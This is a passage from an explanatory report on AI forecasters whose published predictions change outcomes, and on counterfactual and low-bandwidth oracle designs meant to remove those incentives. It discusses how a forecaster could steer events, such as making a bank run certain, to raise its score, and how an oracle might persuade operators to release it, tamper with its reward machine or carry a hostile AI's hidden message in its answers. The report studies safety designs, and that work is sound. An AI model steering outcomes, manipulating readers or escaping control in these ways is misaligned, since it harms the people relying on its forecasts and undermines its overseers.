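All these trials measure how far people move towards a target the researchers chose. A hospital using AI to help read chest scans is concerned instead with whether its doctors make better decisions. Missing a case of pneumonia is usually much worse than a false alarm, so developers often train diagnostic models to penalize missed cases more heavily than false alarms.

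Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that weighting a model's errors in training by the decision-maker's trade-offs can backfire. In the two applications they examined, developers would have done better to train the model for plain prediction and apply the trade-offs to its predictions afterwards. Autor and colleagues explain that a diagnostic model must both learn to tell cases apart and choose how to classify them. Weighting the errors gives the right incentive for classifying cases, but can weaken the incentive to learn to tell them apart.

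Suppose half of all scans show pneumonia, and training assigns a penalty of 1.9 to a missed case and 0.1 to a false alarm. A model that has learned nothing can label every scan positive and get an average penalty of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so learning to read the scans perfectly would reduce the penalty by only 0.05. If both errors had a penalty of 1, the same model would average 0.5, and perfect reading would reduce the penalty by ten times as much.

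This result affects how a hospital should test an AI adviser, although it concerns training and doesn't measure persuasion. A model trained to count some errors more heavily than others might make doctors treat more patients, and a trial that aimed to increase treatment could record that as a success. The hospital should instead compare the harm from errors in doctors' final decisions with and without the model, and also test a version that gives plain probabilities. If that version works better, the hospital can also divide the work more clearly, with the model estimating the chance of disease and people deciding how much risk to accept.

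### Stronger systems and repeated advice

A trial measures what one system did under one set of instructions, so a weak effect does not rule out stronger effects from later systems. The conversational trials described here gave instructions to existing models. None trained a model on whether it had changed real people's minds, though a developer could. Velez and colleagues point out that such training can make a model more persuasive. Training a model against a simulated person, as Dezfouli and colleagues did, would be another way to make it more persuasive.

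The debater experiments only partly show how much persuasive power greater capability would add. Today's AI had no lead over the coached debaters once the researchers limited the speed and length of its responses. A more capable system might choose better arguments and keep a lead under the same limits, but the experiments can't show whether it would. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, so the results measure how well it can persuade when instructed, not whether it would try to unprompted.

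Repeated advice is harder to predict because nobody knows how the effects of successive conversations combine. Suppose one conversation moves opinion by 12.9 points and this falls to 1.9 over ten months at a constant rate, so that about 83% remains after each month. If a new conversation every month always added another 12.9 points, the total effect would level off at

12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.826) ≈ 74 points,

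which is implausibly large on a 100-point scale. If each conversation merely restored the original effect, it would never exceed 12.9. The weekly surveys in the covert trial showed no clear build-up, but they tested brief remarks, and Oberman's model of reliance concerns something else, the growing habit of doing what an adviser recommends.

Ethics also limits how much a trial can put at stake. Akbulut and colleagues kept possible losses small because they considered it indefensible to cause participants real harm. Evidence about larger decisions may have to come from events researchers don't control, such as the ChatGPT outages that reduced share trading.

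Researchers could still measure growing reliance safely by randomly assigning people to one, five or twenty sessions with an accurate adviser, then giving everyone the same bad advice about a small sum of money. If more people followed it after twenty sessions than after one, the difference would show how much control over their decisions the adviser had gained by being right. A second test a month later, with no sessions in between, would show how quickly that control fades.

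## Forecasters whose published forecasts change the outcome

A forecast can change what people do even if it contains no argument, because people prepare for what they expect. Their preparations sometimes cause or prevent the event. In the best-known case, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948, depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, hurry to withdraw their money, and so make it fail. The encyclopedia article *Self-fulfilling prophecy* quotes Merton's contrast with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

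Other forecasts become wrong because people act on them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends a small country road to everyone leaving a concert, and so fills the road with traffic. It also describes American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. The schools hope this help will make the forecasts wrong, so perfect accuracy would suggest that it wasn't working.

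### Whether a public forecast can be right

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing one would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a correct public forecast can exist.

A hypothetical candidate gets 60% of the vote when the published forecast is 50%, but loses 0.2 percentage points for every point the forecast rises above 50%, because some supporters decide they needn't vote. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, since it produces a result of 58%, but a forecast of 58.3% would be correct. A forecast that is still correct after people have read it and acted on it is called a *fixed point*.

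*Performative Prediction* explains the general argument with a graph that has the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both from 0 to 100%. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the result equals the forecast. The curve of results starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge, so an unbroken curve has to meet the diagonal somewhere. A curve with a jump may miss it. For example, if the candidate gets 60% whenever the forecast is 50% or lower and 40% whenever it is higher, no single number is correct.

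The 1954 proofs do not include a method for finding a fixed point. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a learning algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, even when the curve has jumps. The algorithm does this by choosing at random among several forecasts. With the jumpy electorate, it could switch between 50% and slightly over 50%. The average forecast would then equal the average result, although each forecast would be off by about ten points.

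### Stable forecasts and best-scoring forecasts

*Performative prediction* is the general name for a prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues turned it into a machine learning problem in 2020. They separated two goals that coincide when forecasts have no influence. Let Loss(a, b) be the average error of forecast a in the world that follows from announcing b. Then

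a forecast s is *stable* if Loss(s, s) ≤ Loss(a, s) for every a;

a forecast o is *optimal* if Loss(o, o) ≤ Loss(a, a) for every a.

A stable forecast has the lowest error of any forecast in the world that results from publishing it. An optimal forecast has the lowest error when each forecast is judged in the world that would result from publishing that forecast. If the loss comes from a strictly proper scoring rule and the forecaster may report any probability, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, meaning the forecasts that match the probabilities that result from publishing them.

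Stability is easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can test for stability with data collected after releasing one model, but testing for optimality requires knowing what would have happened after every other forecast. Developers may also reach a stable forecast just by retraining on new data, as long as people don't react too strongly to each new version.

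It is less clear which goal is better. A ratings agency could be so influential that whatever chance of default it announces becomes the true chance. If it announces 50% for every company, half of them default, and its record looks perfectly calibrated. But investors can't use its ratings to tell which companies will fail, and the average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible here. Announcing 0% or 100% would give an error of zero. Perdomo proved that forecasts can pass every such calibration test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

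Perdomo counts this against fixed points, because the forecaster could have predicted better by steering the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues also think the optimal forecast is typically more desirable, because it has the lowest error. This preference seems wrong for a powerful AI system, because an agency that announces certain default for every company is as accurate as one that announces certain survival. Developers could also score the forecaster on whether companies survive, but they would then have to specify which outcomes they want, and the forecaster would openly pursue them.

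### A bank run, worked through

Oesterheld and colleagues study a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. The true chance of a run after the announcement is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the three fixed points. The same bank, with the same accounts, can have an honest forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%. The quadratic score from the first section gives:

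| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

The newspaper gets the highest score by announcing that a bank run is certain. That forecast is inaccurate, because the chance of a run after the announcement is about 95%. It is also harmful, because the newspaper could have announced a 10% chance, which would have been accurate and left the bank probably safe.

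The reason is visible if the average score is written in terms of the true chance q:

score = q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

The last term is the penalty for inaccuracy. When forecasts have no influence, q is fixed and the forecaster can only reduce that penalty. Here the forecaster can also change the first two terms, which are largest when the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible. Moving the forecast from 0.9 to 1 raises their sum from 0.82 to 0.898 and increases the penalty by only 0.006.

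*Performative Prediction* splits such a gain into learning, which means fitting the present world better, and steering, which means moving to a world that is easier to fit. Suppose the newspaper has been announcing 90%. If the true chance stayed at 90%, announcing 100% would lower the score from 0.82 to 0.80. But the new announcement frightens more depositors, which raises the score from 0.80 to 0.892. Learning therefore contributes −0.02 and steering +0.092, so the whole gain comes from steering.

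Restricting the AI to honest forecasts would remove the error, but the AI could still publish a dangerous forecast. The forecasts of 10% and 90% score exactly the same, and the bank will probably collapse if the AI publishes one of them.

### How general the problem is

The bank's curve is invented, and a forecaster would have to know the curve to exploit it. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore asked how much the result depends on the particular curve and scoring rule.

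Very little does. Let f′(p) be how far the true chance moves for each unit of change in the forecast. At a fixed point, raising the report slightly changes the quadratic score at the rate

(4p − 2) × f′(p).

This rate is zero only if p is exactly 0.5 or the forecast has no influence at that point. At the bank's 90% fixed point the rate is about 1, so announcing 91% instead gains about 0.01. Other strictly proper rules have a similar condition. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the response curve is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth range of possibilities, a best-scoring report has zero probability of being a fixed point. The theorem covers smooth scoring rules and reports that give every outcome a nonzero probability.

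They also proved a limit on the error. For two outcomes and the quadratic score, it works out as

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|,

where L is the most the true chance can move per unit of change in the forecast. The error can therefore never exceed half of L. Even a modest influence can reach that limit. Take an event whose only honest forecast is 87.5%, where each extra point in the forecast adds 0.2 of a point to the true chance. The best-scoring report is 100%, and the event then happens 90% of the time. The report scores 0.80 and the honest one 0.78.

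With two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a different proper rule whose rewards grow exponentially along the probability scale. But if the influence is 0.2, keeping the error below about 0.7 percentage points makes accuracy near a probability of two-thirds about 11 times as important as accuracy near one-half. If the influence is 1, the factor is about 130,000, and a model trained this way might hardly learn to predict events near one-half. Every rule that achieves the same accuracy has some version of this problem. The new rule also still selects among fixed points, always the highest or the lowest. For the bank, that means 90% or 10%, depending on which direction the designer chose for the rule.

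The repair fails with three or more outcomes, such as a run, a takeover or neither, because no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error for a given amount of influence. In 948 simulated worlds with five outcomes, the best-scoring reports under the quadratic score differed from the true probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers.

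Changing the training procedure works better than changing the rule. The forecaster can treat the true chance as fixed while it improves its report, then check the new true chance and repeat. In the bank example, a newspaper that starts at 50% finds that the true chance is 47.6%, announces that next, and gradually moves down to 10%. One that starts at 70% moves up to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues think a system trained this way could be safer, because its forecasts end up honest and it does not choose a fixed point to serve any goal. But the bank's future then depends on the newspaper's first forecast, which might worry depositors. Other designs discussed later avoid the choice between fixed points by scoring answers that no one has read, asking for a forecast for each option, or reporting a range.

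### The parable of Predict-O-Matic

Users of the forum LessWrong debated whether a system trained only to predict would find such high-scoring reports. The debate began in October 2019 with *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story by the researcher Abram Demski.

In the story, a company has built a machine meant only to make accurate predictions. According to *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, the resulting problems include self-fulfilling prophecies and a gradual push towards a world that is easier to predict. One character worries that stocks will rise or fall because the machine says so, and that many people will base their votes on its predictions. An engineer reasons that the machine does not really separate its answer from the event, so the chance of the event given the answer "just has to be one". A mathematician objects that many algorithms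 would never settle on a self-fulfilling answer, and might cycle through answers or wander among them for ever.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that nothing makes an ordinary learning algorithm treat itself as special. It looks for patterns in its data, which can't include a prediction it hasn't made yet. A human analyst about to publish a warning about a share might consider how investors will react, then revise the warning until it would still be accurate after publication. Maxwell argued that somebody has to build this check into an algorithm as an extra step.

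Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, doubted that the step would stay missing. A capable predictor needs machinery for making predictions and, if its data contain enough about the predictor, a model of how that predictor behaves. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and using the same machinery for both is simpler than storing it twice. A system that did this would in effect have identified itself.

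Lukas Finnveden traced much of the disagreement to how the machine is trained. If developers train it on past events and then freeze it, its predictions can't affect the outcomes used to score them, so training doesn't reward self-fulfilling answers. If they release each prediction and score it on what happens next, training will favor versions that find fixed points, because those versions will be right more often. Maxwell agreed that the second method was closer to reinforcement learning and said the earlier reply had been about the first. Developers might not notice the difference, since both methods look like training on outcomes. FutureWorld, the system from the first section that retrains on the next day's results, uses the second method, though readers could do little to affect the outcomes of many of its questions.

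Vanessa Kosoy showed that a learner can reach a self-fulfilling answer without any model of itself. In her example, a system predicts A or B in each round. A prediction of A comes true 99% of the time, and a prediction of B always comes true. The system wrongly assumes that each outcome has a fixed probability, estimates it from experience, and predicts each outcome as often as it expects that outcome to happen. If it predicts B half the time, B happens in 50.5% of rounds, so it raises its estimate for B and predicts B slightly more often. This continues until it always predicts B, without the system ever comparing the two policies or learning that its predictions affect the outcome.

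Demski gave a version involving a person who likes following predictions and keeps asking the machine what they will do next. The person's behavior becomes a little more regular each time, the machine learns the pattern, and the two settle into an unintended routine. Maxwell accepted the general point in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, and added that two machines with no knowledge of themselves could produce the same effect by predicting each other.

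So a predictor's forecasts can become self-fulfilling even if it does not model itself. Self-knowledge matters more for the worse behaviour in the bank example, where the forecaster picks the announcement whose effects raise its score. Announcing 100% for the bank requires something to compare the results of different announcements, whereas Kosoy's learner gradually settles on one self-consistent answer.

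### Four ways ordinary training could produce it

Standard training adjusts a model to fit the outcome it was given and does not trace how the model's answer changed that outcome. Rubi Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which the behaviour could appear anyway:

- The model searches over possible predictions and picks the one with the highest expected score. Developers might build this in, or the model might learn it.
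- Something other than the usual training step selects among models, as in Krueger and colleagues' populations of learners or a market that keeps the most successful product.
- The model learns to predict from historical data, where it had no influence, and then generalises badly once it knows that its forecasts can change the result.
- Developers stop relying on gradient-based updates, the small corrections that produce today's models, and create powerful systems in some other way.

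Learning from historical data is the route that poses the most difficulty for Finnveden's distinction, because it starts from the arrangement that looked safe. A model that has learned to choose the report that will score well behaves the same on past data as one that has learned to report what is likely, and the two differ only after release. Finnveden thought a frozen model would probably not choose reports by how well they will score, and Hudson claims only that it could.

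### Testing whether forecasts change outcomes

Forecasts can be well calibrated and still change outcomes, as the ratings agency's perfect record shows. Comparing outcomes after high and low forecasts doesn't isolate the forecasts' effect either, because patients whom a hospital's model rates as high-risk were already sicker.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, remove this difference by randomising the predictions themselves. For each case, a computer in effect tosses a coin between yes and no, and the researchers then compare the outcomes of the two groups. A developer can run this test while still collecting data, before training a model. The number of cases needed in each group is about

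N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²],

where a and b are the rates of the outcome after each prediction and 3.841 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. If 20% of borrowers default after a low-risk label and 30% after a high-risk one, N is 144. If the rates are 24% and 25%, it is about 14,200. These figures are on the low side. The formula gives the size at which the expected result only just reaches the threshold, so a test that large would miss a real effect about half the time. Catching it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many cases.

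Some effects will therefore be too small to find with a limited budget. Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommendations at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, position affected clicks in the men's section but had no detectable effect in the women's. The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records. A position on a page isn't really a forecast, so this mainly shows that the test can run on real data.

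A more serious limit is that the test compares averages. If a high-risk label makes some borrowers more careful and leads others to give up, the two effects may cancel out and the test will find no effect. A positive result therefore shows that predictions affect outcomes, but a negative result doesn't rule it out. Outcomes that take years to arrive cause a further delay.

Once a system is in use, developers can keep a *hold-out set*, a group of people who are treated without regard to the model's predictions. Fybish and Susnjak note that this provides unbiased data for retraining but raises ethical concerns in high-stakes settings, since some of those people may miss out on useful help. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) proposes a detector to help developers determine whether a model is causing the changes they see in their data. Ordinary detectors can detect such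 changes but cannot distinguish the model's influence from shifts that would have happened anyway. The researchers tested their detector on three datasets to which they had artificially added this kind of influence.

These methods suit systems that make many separate predictions about many people, but they are much less useful to the newspaper. Publishing random forecasts of bank runs could ruin a sound bank, and no group of depositors could serve as a hold-out because every depositor can read the same forecast.

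## Oracles rewarded only when nobody reads the answer

In the bank example, the forecaster was scored on the same forecast that frightened depositors. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. The paper assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would get the operators to release it.

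### How the procedure works

Suppose the fund manager asks what profit a company will make next quarter.

1. The oracle writes its answer to a store that nobody can read yet.
2. A random draw decides whether this is an *erasure event*. The chance might be 1 in 100, and the oracle cannot predict the result.
3. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the manager see the answer.
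4. With an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the company's accounts, compares the profit with the hidden answer and gives the oracle a score.

The score comes from a proper scoring rule, such as the squared error with a minus sign. If F is the profit and o the oracle's answer, then

average reward = P(erasure) × average of −(F − o)² over erasure events.

The oracle cannot change the chance of an erasure. If m is the expected profit given an erasure, the average on the right equals

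−(variance of F) − (o − m)².

Nobody reads the answer in these cases, so it cannot affect m or the variance. Only the last term depends on the answer, and it is largest when o = m. Unlike the newspaper's AI, this oracle cannot raise its score by making a bank run more certain. It also cannot raise its score by persuading the manager to connect it to the internet, because its answers are scored only when nobody reads them.

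The oracle also doesn't have to choose between fixed points. In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each have been accurate if people had seen them, but the probability of a run when nobody has seen a forecast has only one value.

This argument holds for answers of any length. Operators can ask many questions at once and add up the scores. They can also ask for the most likely outcome together with its probability. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the oracle names one and states a probability p. It scores 2p − p² if that candidate wins and −p² otherwise. Its average score is highest when p is the candidate's true probability, and then equals p². That is 0.25 for the favourite and 0.09 for the runner-up, so the oracle does best by naming the favourite.

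### The same design as a diagram

Everitt and colleagues applied their 2019 diagram analysis to this design. An ordinary question-answering system has a path from its answer, through the state of the world, to its reward. They describe the counterfactual oracle as switching at random between two modes, each of which breaks that path in a different place:

| Mode | What happens | Missing link |
|---|---|---|
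| Read mode | People read the answer, and the reward is always 0 | World → reward |
| Reward mode | Nobody reads the answer, and the reward is 1 or −1 depending on whether it was correct | Answer → world |

In reward mode, a more convenient world would still benefit the system, but it cannot bring one about because nobody reads its answer. Its answers can affect the world only in read mode, when they earn no reward. Neither diagram contains a complete path from the answer through the operator to the score, so neither allows a control incentive.

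The diagrams cover one question at a time. If the manager reads Monday's answer, it may influence what she asks on Tuesday, and the system may erase and score Tuesday's answer. A path then runs from Monday's answer to Tuesday's reward. The design is therefore safe only if the oracle treats each question as a separate task, as Armstrong and O'Rourke state. It is harder to say whether training can ensure this.

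### Twenty-six companies

To show what the answers mean, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained an oracle to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no forecast in circulation, the companies would earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people see the forecast, investors and customers react to it, and the actual profit is

0.7 × undisturbed profit + 0.6 × forecast.

For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, a well-trained oracle forecasts 6, because that is what the company earns in erasure events. When the forecast becomes public, the company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. A public forecast x would be correct only if x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5.

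The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and its only input was which company the question concerned. It learned from erasure events alone. Its squared error in those events fell to zero, but its error on public forecasts did not. According to the formula, a perfect oracle misses each public result by 30% of the undisturbed profit. This gives a mean squared error of about 19, or a typical miss of 4.4 when the average undisturbed profit is 12.5.

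The experiment shows that the oracle learns to answer a different question from the one most readers would have in mind. It doesn't test whether the design is safe, because a network this simple could not have manipulated anyone.

### A forecast for a world the reader is not in

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, raises this as an objection to the whole approach. The oracle's answer is conditional on nobody learning it, and anyone who reads it knows that this condition is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes what would happen if nobody had read it rather than what will happen.

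How much this matters depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. It makes no difference to a forecast of the temperature in Dallas, and very little to a profit forecast that one small investor keeps private. It matters more for the bank. Suppose the chance of a run is 20% if the newspaper prints nothing. If the oracle answers 20% and the newspaper prints it, the chance falls to 15.8% by the formula from the previous section. This error is harmless, since depositors are calmer than they would have been. But if the chance were 70% with nothing printed, printing that forecast would raise it to 71.8%.

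A reader who knows how people will react to an answer can correct it. Someone who knew the rule for the 26 companies could correct the forecast of 6 to 7.8. But the correction is accurate only if it stays private, because publishing 7.8 would raise the profit to 8.88.

Sometimes the reader needs the undisturbed forecast. American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate want to know what will happen *without* extra help, so that they can help those pupils. A counterfactual oracle could give them that forecast, and it would have no incentive to favor pupils whose outcomes are easy to predict. But in erasure events, the district would have to leave pupils without the help that a forecast would have prompted, which is the same ethical problem as with a hold-out set.

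Heitzig's objection is therefore strongest for public forecasts that people want to rely on as descriptions of what will happen. The later discussion of Scientist AI covers Heitzig's own proposal, a range of probabilities that stays correct after people read it.

### The cost of rare erasures

Every erasure deprives the operators of an answer they wanted, so they have reason to keep erasures rare. But the oracle learns only from the erased answers. If 1 in 100 answers is erased, it takes 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 scored answers, and a question about quarterly profits may take three months to resolve. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe this kind of training as expensive and slow, and note that it gives up opportunities to learn useful information.

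Operators could erase fewer answers by training the oracle on past data first and then using erasures to keep it up to date. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes the design similarly. In machine learning terms, an erasure means that the system has chosen that question as a training example. Because training never stops, the oracle can adapt when the world changes, but it may perform badly, and perhaps dangerously, until it has adapted.

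The rarer the erasures, the more securely operators also have to prevent readers from changing the reward. Suppose an accurate answer earns 1 point in an erasure event and erasures happen 1% of the time. An accurate answer then earns 0.01 points on average. Now suppose a manipulative answer earns nothing when erased, but when read has a 2% chance of getting its reader to give the oracle a full point, perhaps by altering the training records. It earns 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 points on average, about twice as much as the accurate answer. The proof rules this out by assuming that the reward is final before anyone reads the answer.

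### Questions that a machine cannot score

The automatic system must be able to score a hidden answer. A share price is easy to look up, but many useful questions can't be answered until somebody runs a test. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's reply is informative only if, after an erasure, doctors test the treatment and the result reaches the scoring system. A hospital that used the oracle to avoid expensive trials would still have to run some of them, chosen by the random draw instead of by how promising they looked.

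One way to widen the range of questions is to ask the oracle what people would have produced. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that the best suggestions for this design did this to automate or speed up difficult human work. For example, a company could ask for the report that ten of its engineers would write if they spent six months on a problem. In 99 cases out of 100, the company would get the predicted report almost at once. In the remaining case, the prediction would stay hidden while the engineers did the six months of work, and a program would then measure how closely it matched their report.

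The company then pays for 1% of the work and gets the rest for the cost of running the oracle. But the measure of similarity has to be good enough to reward the right content and simple enough that the oracle can't exploit it, which is difficult for long documents. A report better than the engineers' own would also score lower. Wei Dai adds that an oracle that can't predict people exactly might produce the work of something that resembles a person but has different values.

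### When other answers reach the same readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke say that operators who still want an answer after an erasure must not put the same question to a second oracle. In the earlier example, the company's undisturbed profit is 6. If the operators ask a second oracle after each erasure and publish its forecast of 6, the company earns 7.8 in the events that score the first oracle, so the first oracle learns to answer 7.8. The next time the first oracle's answer is not erased, the operators publish 7.8 and the company earns 8.88, so the forecast matches neither the undisturbed profit nor the actual one.

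Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would obey such a rule. People who need an answer would probably ask again, perhaps by rewording the question or splitting it into parts. If they ask the same oracle each time, its hidden answers are scored on outcomes that its other answers may have influenced. For this company, training would push the forecast from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88 and 9.53, and eventually towards 10.5, the fixed point that the design was supposed to avoid. For the bank, which has three fixed points, the result could depend on where the process started.

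Two organisations can cause the same problem without breaking any rule. In an example from Rubi and Johannes, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle answers as if its own forecast were hidden, but the other oracle's forecast is still public. Suppose the two firms forecast the company's profit instead, and the public reacts to one forecast as strongly as to two that agree. Each oracle's best answer is then 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's. Both conditions hold only when each oracle answers 10.5.

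The firms could fix this by sharing one random draw, so that both forecasts are erased together. Competitors would then have to agree on the procedure and go without answers at the same time. Alternatively, each oracle could predict a world in which no oracles exist or can exist, which Rubi and Johannes think is necessary to prevent these interactions. But nobody knows how to train an oracle to do this. Erasures sometimes happen, so they provide real outcomes to learn from, whereas no random draw can produce a world without oracles. Forecasts about such a world would also be less useful, because it would differ from ours in many other ways.

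### Messages from the world the oracle predicts

Hiding an oracle's answer stops it from influencing readers, but the oracle may still predict what other powerful agents will do. Wei Dai points out that an oracle might foresee a hostile agent, such as a dangerous AI or an unfriendly government, taking control of its reward. The answer that earns the oracle the most reward could then be one that serves that agent at the users' expense.

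Suppose the operators ask for a share price one year ahead, and a hostile AI will take over the stock exchange within that year if the oracle's answer stays hidden. That AI could set the price to a number whose digits encode a message. An accurate oracle would predict that number. In the 99 cases out of 100 when the answer isn't erased, the operators would receive the message, even though the oracle had only tried to be accurate.

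This requires the hostile AI to have an unusual motive, since it would have to make an effort in a world where nobody reads the answer to benefit a similar system in a world where somebody does. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent would do this. The danger also arises only if such an AI would probably have appeared anyway, so it is less of a concern for today's forecasts than for an oracle that people consult while building very powerful AI.

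The length of the answer matters too. A price between $0 and $1,000, rounded to the nearest dollar, can carry about 10 bits of information, or roughly two letters. The same price quoted to a millionth of a dollar can carry about 30 bits, or six letters. A predicted engineering report could hold a complete program, so the design's most useful application is also its riskiest. Operators could round the answers, ask only about the near future, or use the other design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, which restricts the oracle to a short list of replies.

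### Whether training produces the intended oracle

The derivation shows which answer earns the highest reward, but it does not show that a trained system will reason as intended. The random draw helps considerably. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* contrasts this approach with the usual one, in which developers collect data, train a system and then release it. The data gradually go out of date, and the system may rely on patterns that held only in training. With erasures, the training examples are a random sample of the questions people ask, and the draw comes after the oracle has answered, so the oracle cannot give honest answers when they will be scored and manipulative ones when they will be read.

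This design addresses one of the earlier routes to self-fulfilling forecasts, in which a model learns from past data and then behaves differently after release. An oracle that shaped its forecasts to influence readers would be less accurate in erasure events, and training would correct it. The protection is weaker for rare behaviour. If the oracle gives a manipulative answer once in 10,000 questions and erasures happen 1% of the time, such an answer will come up in training about once in a million questions, and by then people will have read about 99 others.

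Several kinds of system could also pass the same training. Rubi and Johannes distinguish an oracle that doesn't know people will read its answers from one that knows but answers as if they won't. They consider the ignorant oracle safer because it has no conception of readers to influence. Erasure training seems more likely to produce the knowing one. To keep a capable system ignorant of its own existence, developers would have to find and remove that knowledge, or censor the training data enough that the system couldn't infer it.

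A knowing oracle might also care about future questions. If it had learned to maximise its total accuracy over all the questions it would ever answer, it would benefit from a rapid stream of easy ones, whereas an oracle that had learned to minimise its total error would benefit from answering as few as possible. Either oracle could gain from slightly distorting an answer if that changed what the operators asked later.

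It is unclear how likely training is to produce this. In the discussion of the 2019 post, Wei Dai argued that ordinary gradient-based training would remove such a habit, because distorting an answer raises the error on the current question. Evan Hubinger replied that a system might learn to optimize for later consequences in general and continue past the point where its task is supposed to end. He added that choosing among several oracles by their performance across many questions would reward this behaviour directly, much as the outer loop did in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues.

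Alex Turner, another safety researcher, objected that the scoring system is a physical machine, and that an intelligent oracle might tamper with it. Paul Christiano, who had proposed a similar training method, answered that training does not push a system towards tampering, so the problem is what goals the system happens to learn. Wei Dai agreed, but called the safe oracle "a rather unnatural kind of agent" for training to arrive at. An oracle that aims for a good recorded score might alter the record, and one that aims to match the real outcome might try to change that outcome. The safe oracle has to aim for a match while acting as if it could not affect the outcome, even if it could.

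Rubi and Johannes are somewhat more hopeful. They think it at least plausible that training will by default produce an oracle that considers only the current question, though they knew of no way to guarantee or test for this. They also see some reason to expect that an oracle will simply report its estimates, because that takes less computation than also working out which report would score best.

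## Oracles limited to a few answers or to checkable ones

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* can reply only with an item from a short list the operators drew up in advance. Its answer can still affect its score through the operator, so it may still have an incentive to steer, but the list limits how much it can do so.

### A short list and a deadline

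The shortest useful list contains only "yes" and "no". A longer one might contain company names, or every message below a certain length if the operators can estimate how long a dangerous message would have to be. The operators leave out any message they think might get the oracle released.

Suppose the fund manager lists five companies and asks which share will do best next week. The oracle names one, she acts on the answer, and at the end of the week she ranks the five shares. The reward is

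(5 − rank) ÷ (5 − 1),

so naming the best share earns 1, the middle one 0.5 and the worst one 0. The episode then ends, and nothing that happens later affects this reward. Without that deadline, the oracle could benefit from a series of answers that are each harmless alone but dangerous together.

The manager trades before the oracle's answer is scored, so her trades may affect which share rises most. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer if the oracle stays silent is still the best once it has answered. Suppose shares A, B and C would rise by 5%, 3% and 1% if the oracle stayed silent, and naming a share adds 1 point. Naming B lifts it only to 4%, so A is still the only best answer. If naming a share adds 10 points, whichever share the oracle names will rise most, even C. Any of the three answers would then get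 full marks, because the oracle would be choosing the top share rather than predicting it.

There is no obvious way to score the answers to some useful questions. For example, a foundation that asks which research project to fund never learns how the rejected projects would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice performs than the random one. They allow this judgement to be entirely subjective. That brings back the weakness of chatbots trained on approval, because judges who know which project the oracle picked may favour it. The foundation would do well to hide the oracle's choice from them.

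### Counting the channel in bits

A *bit* is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. An answer chosen from a list of m possible answers carries at most log₂(m) bits, which is 1 bit for yes or no, 5 bits for 32 answers and 10 bits for 1,024.

This count limits how much harm a hostile oracle can add. Imagine that the operators drew an answer from the list at random and acted on it as if the oracle had chosen it. Let e be the probability that this leads to harm. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the probabilities of harm after each answer, then e is their average, and

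h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ = m × e.

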